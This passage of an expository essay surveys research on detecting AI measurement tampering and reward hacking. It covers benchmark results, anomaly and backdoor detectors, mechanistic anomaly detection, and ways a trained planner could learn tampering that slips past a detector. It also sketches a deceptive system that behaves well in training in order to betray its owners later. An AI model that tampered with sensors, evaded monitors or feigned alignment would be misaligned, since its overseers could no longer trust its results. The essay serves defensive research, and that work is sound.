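A benchmark rate can't substitute for a rate in ordinary use either, because the tasks, instructions and flaws differ. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects unverified reports from users and uses a language model to sort them by type. The model labeled 217 of the 3,607 reports (6%) as reward hacking. That percentage is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many false passes users never noticed.

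## Testing whether a good reading came about in the usual way

An owner who knows that 1% of 10,000 passes are false still doesn't know which 100 to reject. Auditing every pass may cost too much, so some researchers want to judge each pass by its cause. A model that predicts a diamond on the screen may calculate that prediction differently for a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal than for one that puts a picture in front of the camera. If it does, the owner could compare each new pass with passes already known to be true and reject any new pass that came about differently.

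### The measurement-tampering benchmarks

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on this idea. They built four sets of texts, each describing a situation where several sensors report on one fact. In the trusted part of each set, the readings always match the fact. In the untrusted part, all the sensors sometimes report success when the wanted result is absent, and a detector gets no labels showing when this happens.

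| Dataset | Fact of interest | Sensors | False share of untrusted passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python vault | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | 20% |
| Stories | An AI system in the story will reach its profit target | A bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | 45% |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Three features of a revised version of the text | 9% |
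| Programs | A program is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | 11% |

The researchers created the false passes by writing code or prompting a language model, not by training an AI system to tamper. Trusted programs in the Python vault use only 29 simple action templates, none of which can produce a false pass. Untrusted programs can also use 76 harder templates, some of which replace the diamond with a rock of the same hardness or overwrite the function that prints the vault's contents.

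In each experiment, a language model first learned to predict the readings from the text. The researchers then tried to turn it into a tampering detector, usually by training a probe on its internal activity. The method that did best on most of the datasets used examples of failed tampering. If two sensors report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to separate these mixed cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the sensors reported success. They hoped that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model.

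A second probe learned to separate trusted passes from untrusted ones, in case false passes looked more unusual than true ones. A third method erased the information that separates passes from failures across the whole dataset, then trained a probe on what was left, using only trusted cases. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the whole model but never showed it the combined verdict for untrusted passes, so that it would have to base that verdict on whatever produced passes in the trusted data.

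Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random true pass above a random false one. In the vault, the probe trained on mixed readings scored 0.93, the probe for strange passes 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All four methods beat simple baselines, such as training on the trusted data alone. A probe trained on the true answers served as the upper bound, but the paper is inconsistent about how close the four methods came to it in the vault.

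Results on the other datasets were worse. The probe trained on mixed readings was the best method for the stories and the text properties, but scored well below the ceiling on both. For the programs, no method beat the baselines. An honest mistake can make a program fail some tests and pass others, so mixed readings there aren't evidence of tampering.

The best method, a probe, stopped working on a variant of the stories in which each text stated explicitly whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to recognize whether the auditor would notice tampering, rather than tampering itself. Training a whole new model on the mixed cases, instead of a probe, brought the score back to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions.

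The vault test also left out every case in which the diamond was safe but at least one sensor would have reported it safe regardless. The score of 0.93 therefore doesn't measure how the detector would handle a plan that both protects the diamond and tampers with a camera.

Critics have complained that nobody has defined measurement tampering precisely enough to separate it from other ways of gaming a score. The benchmark's creators partly agree, writing in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that they have found no definition that would settle whether a given dataset has the right structure. The failures are hard to interpret because of this. The detectors may be too weak to catch tampering in programs, or the program dataset may not contain anything that should count as tampering.

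### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one of a group of characters like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it named one of a group like "Bob". Anomaly detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with a few of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

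The best method averaged 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 for every subject except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and subject. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob. Most subjects became harder when the researchers added more names, so part of the earlier success probably came from recognizing "Alice".

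The Llama detector scored 0.81 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, and 0.77 where they differ. So it could detect the faulty rule even when the rule happened to give the right answer, as a test of causes is supposed to do. But an owner who only wants to reject false passes would count those detections as false alarms.

All the detectors so far read a model's activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects both the model's outputs on trusted examples and the output being checked. If these outputs depend on the same parts of the model, a change that damages one will tend to damage the other. A low correlation between the effects suggests that the output being checked has a different cause.

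They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a developer or attacker has trained into a model and that only a particular trigger sets off. In one test, the model wrote a hostile sentence whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, and the best of four older detectors based on activations scored 0.76. In another test, they trained the model so that its activations looked alike with and without the trigger. The new method scored 1.00, and the four older detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91. Because this training targeted detectors that read activations, the result is little evidence of how the new method would perform on a model trained to evade it.

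Rare backdoors were harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues rated defenses for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for checking images one at a time scored 0.93 when 5% of the training images carried the trigger, but 0.63 when 0.1% did. The method also takes much more computation than reading activations, and it needs examples for which the owner trusts both the model's answers and the reasons for them.

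In a further test, photographs of house numbers, which were not in the classifier's training data, formed their own clusters far from the ordinary images. The paper presents this as evidence that the method detects many kinds of anomaly. The result also means a harmless but unfamiliar case can look like an anomaly.

### Explaining the passes on trusted data

These detectors measure whether a new pass resembles the trusted ones. The Alignment Research Center also wants to explain why the trusted passes occur. Its proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, starts from an explanation of why a network so often predicts a diamond, in terms of the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives. The method then tests whether that explanation applies to each new pass. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two video frames, the picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation,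 that the same atoms stayed where they were, no longer holds.

Suppose the explanation attributes trusted passes to three mechanisms. An undisturbed diamond accounts for 90% of them, a lock that stopped a thief for 9.9%, and sensor faults for 0.1%. The owner doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but has prepared the trusted data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones account for less than 0.5% in total. The method then works as follows:

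1. List every set of mechanisms that together explain at least 99.5% of the trusted passes. Every such set must include the undisturbed diamond and the lock, but it can leave out the sensor faults.
2. For a new pass, find the set on this list that explains it least well.
3. Accept the pass if even that set explains it, and flag it otherwise.

The method accepts a new pass if every set on the list explains it and flags it otherwise, so nobody has to describe tampering in advance. Every set explains a pass produced by a lock, but the set without sensor faults doesn't explain one produced by a sensor fault.

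This caution can cause false alarms. If 1,000 harmless mechanisms each account for 0.1% of trusted passes, the method can leave out any one of them, so it will flag every pass. The owner could lower the limit from 0.5% to below 0.1%, but the trusted data would then have to be that much cleaner. The sets must also consist of mechanisms that the explanation already contains. If a set could be defined as "everything except this case", the method would flag every pass.

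Nobody can yet carry out the first step, finding the explanation, for a realistic network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes part of the difficulty. Current tools can identify which features are active inside a network, but not which mechanisms are. A detector of this kind requires a way to determine what counts as a single mechanism.

### When a new defense looks like tampering

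The method could also flag plans that really do protect the diamond. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. If a planner then invents a trap that catches a thief, the diamond stays safe for a reason that doesn't appear in the trusted data, and the method may flag the trap as strongly as it would a faked camera picture.

The Alignment Research Center suggests using a second sensor to fix this. The camera and the pressure plate both depend on the diamond, so one can trace their readings back to the latest event that caused both. On an undisturbed night, that event is the diamond staying in place. With the trap, the chain of events begins differently, but it still passes through the diamond staying in place before it splits toward the two sensors. If a thief puts a picture in front of the camera and a weight on the plate, the latest event that caused both readings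 is further back, at the thief's plan.

To apply this, the method looks for an explanation that meets three conditions:

- It accounts for nearly all the agreement between camera and plate on trusted data.
- It accounts for each of the two readings, taken separately, in the new case.
- It accounts for as little as possible of their agreement in the new case.

With the trap, the first condition requires the explanation to include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, and the second requires it to include the fact that the trap keeps the diamond safe. Together these facts explain why the sensors agree, so the method accepts the plan. With the thief, the explanation can include the fact that tampering produced the camera's reading and the plate's reading, but omit the fact that the same tampering produced both. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the method flags the plan.

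*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems described by a causal graph. A real change in a quantity can also change whatever depends on it, while an error in measuring the quantity affects only that reading.

The choice of sensors determines which event the method finds. The camera and plate both respond to any object on the pedestal that looks and weighs like a diamond, so a perfect replica left by a thief would be a shared cause of both readings. The method would then seem to accept the pass, as it accepts the trap. Distinguishing the two cases would require a sensor that responds differently to the replica, or some other consequence of the real diamond's presence. The center expects the real world to offer many such relationships, but it has mostly set this proposal aside until it has a workable notion of explanation.

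David Matolcsi doubts that anyone can correctly separate the usual reasons for a good reading from the unusual ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots for the diamond, and an AI system that builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond drops back before it leaves the vault. He finds it hard to believe that any method would accept this as the usual reason for a pass and still reject a faked picture. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could cause a false alarm, while others who have worked on the idea expect alarms only in more outlandish cases. As he says, the disagreement is hard to settle because there is no algorithm to test.

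He also describes a newer proposal from the center, which is to delete parts of a plan at random and predict the readings again. This could expose tampering, because half-finished tampering usually produces inconsistent readings. A plan without tampering may lose the diamond when parts are missing, but the sensors will all show that it is gone. A plan to fake the images from two cameras may now fake only one, so that one screen shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

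Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever but has several gaps. A plan of 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, although he expects an efficient search could handle that. A plan that hires someone else to do the tampering may contain no step whose removal leaves the job half done. The proposal can also wrongly flag an honest system. If a thief is trying to fake the cameras and the AI system defends them, deleting half of the defense leaves some cameras faked and others not. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that looking for evidence of failed tampering has the same problem, and neither group has a solution.

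### Whether distinct causes can always be told apart

All of this assumes that an efficient test exists for telling the usual cause from a different one. The hardest case Paul Christiano has found is the Fermat test, which both primes and Carmichael numbers can pass, but better tests can tell them apart. He says he knows of no function that can produce the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms without some known efficient test to distinguish them.

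He doesn't take much comfort from this. The claim would have to hold for every computation, from number theory to neural networks, and few statements that broad are true. Searching for counterexamples is also hard without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

A computation can also depend on a structure without making it explicit. Suppose a manager wants to know whether every worker can have a different job that they are able to do. The manager can make a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, putting a random number wherever the worker can do the job and zero everywhere else. The determinant of this table, a single number that is quick to compute, is almost certain to be nonzero if a full assignment exists, and is always zero if none does. But it doesn't show who should do which job. Similarly, a predictor might depend on whether someone has tampered with the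 sensors, even if no part of it represents tampering.

A good test may be hard to find, so Christiano would like a recipe that turns any learned predictor into a test that distinguishes the different causes of what it predicts, without much more learning than the predictor required. For the Fermat test, such a recipe would have to produce a better primality test without using any facts about numbers. He gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim that such a recipe exists is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, a solution will have to use some other property of tampering, such as the deliberate effort it may require.

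A simpler version of the problem does have a clear definition of an anomaly. Developers train a fast model to give the same answers as a slow one they trust, and an anomaly is any case where the two models' answers would differ. The task is to detect anomalies without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic about even this version. He compares a neural network that plays chess with a search of every line of play. The two often produce the same move, but he can't imagine explaining why by matching the network's internal activity to steps of the search.

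Deception also makes it harder to decide what counts as the usual cause. Matolcsi points out that a system that behaves well in training and then turns on its owners may have the same reason for both. It may have behaved well because that helped it gain power later, and then betrayed its owners for the same purpose. A test that looks for a new reason would miss the betrayal unless it defined the usual reason narrowly, and a narrow definition would also flag many harmless novelties.

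A researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Christiano's 20% estimate therefore concerns a theorem that nobody has yet stated. The researcher can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at the center can. Many colleagues remain optimistic but have mostly put the problem aside to study first why models perform well.

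### How much an imperfect detector helps

A detector can be useful without a theorem behind it. It works like any other added requirement, so if it catches a fraction h of false passes and wrongly rejects a fraction a of true ones, it multiplies the ratio of false to true passes by

(1 − h) / (1 − a).

The best detector for the Python vault scored 0.93. If the scores of true and false passes are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with this score that is set to catch 95% of false passes also rejects about 33% of true ones. This reduces the ratio of false to true passes to about 7.5% of its original value.

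In the vault's untrusted data, a fifth of the passes were false, so 1,000 passes would include 200 false ones and 800 true ones. The detector would let through 10 of the false passes and 536 of the true ones, reducing the false share from 20% to 1.8%. It would also reject 264 good plans.

The same detector helps much less when true passes are scarce. Against the skilled thief of the earlier example, 99.9% of passes were false, and after the detector removes 95% of the false passes, 98.7% of those remaining are still false. When false passes are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms. If one pass in 1,000 is false, only about one flagged pass in 350 is false. An auditor who checks flagged passes would find errors about three times as fast as one who checks passes at random, but would still spend nearly all their time on good plans.

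These figures hold only while nothing selects plans for getting past the detector. Suppose the ten false passes it missed all use one trick it never recognizes. If developers then train the planner on the accepted plans, training rewards the trick every time but never rewards other kinds of tampering. If the trick becomes 20 times as common, 200 false passes get through alongside the 536 true ones, and the false share rises to 27%. The owner is now worse off than without a detector, because the detector still rejects a third of the true passes and no longer stops any of the false ones.

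Training a system against a detector in effect makes the detector one more sensor to fool. Commenters on the follow-up post by the benchmark's creators objected that such training discourages tampering but also rewards tampering that the detector misses, and they expect a capable enough system to learn to tamper undetected. One reply was that tampering and honest work might differ so clearly inside the model that a fixed detector would be enough. The benchmarks can't settle this, because their texts were fixed in advance and no system was trying to evade the detectors.

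An owner can reduce the danger by treating the detector as a held-out sensor, using it to decide which passes to audit and never to train or guide the planner. As with other held-out sensors, letting the planner retry after each rejection would weaken this protection. To test a detector, Roger and colleagues recommend training agents with an incentive to evade it. If the planner will be optimizing against the detector, the formula should use the hit rate against those agents.
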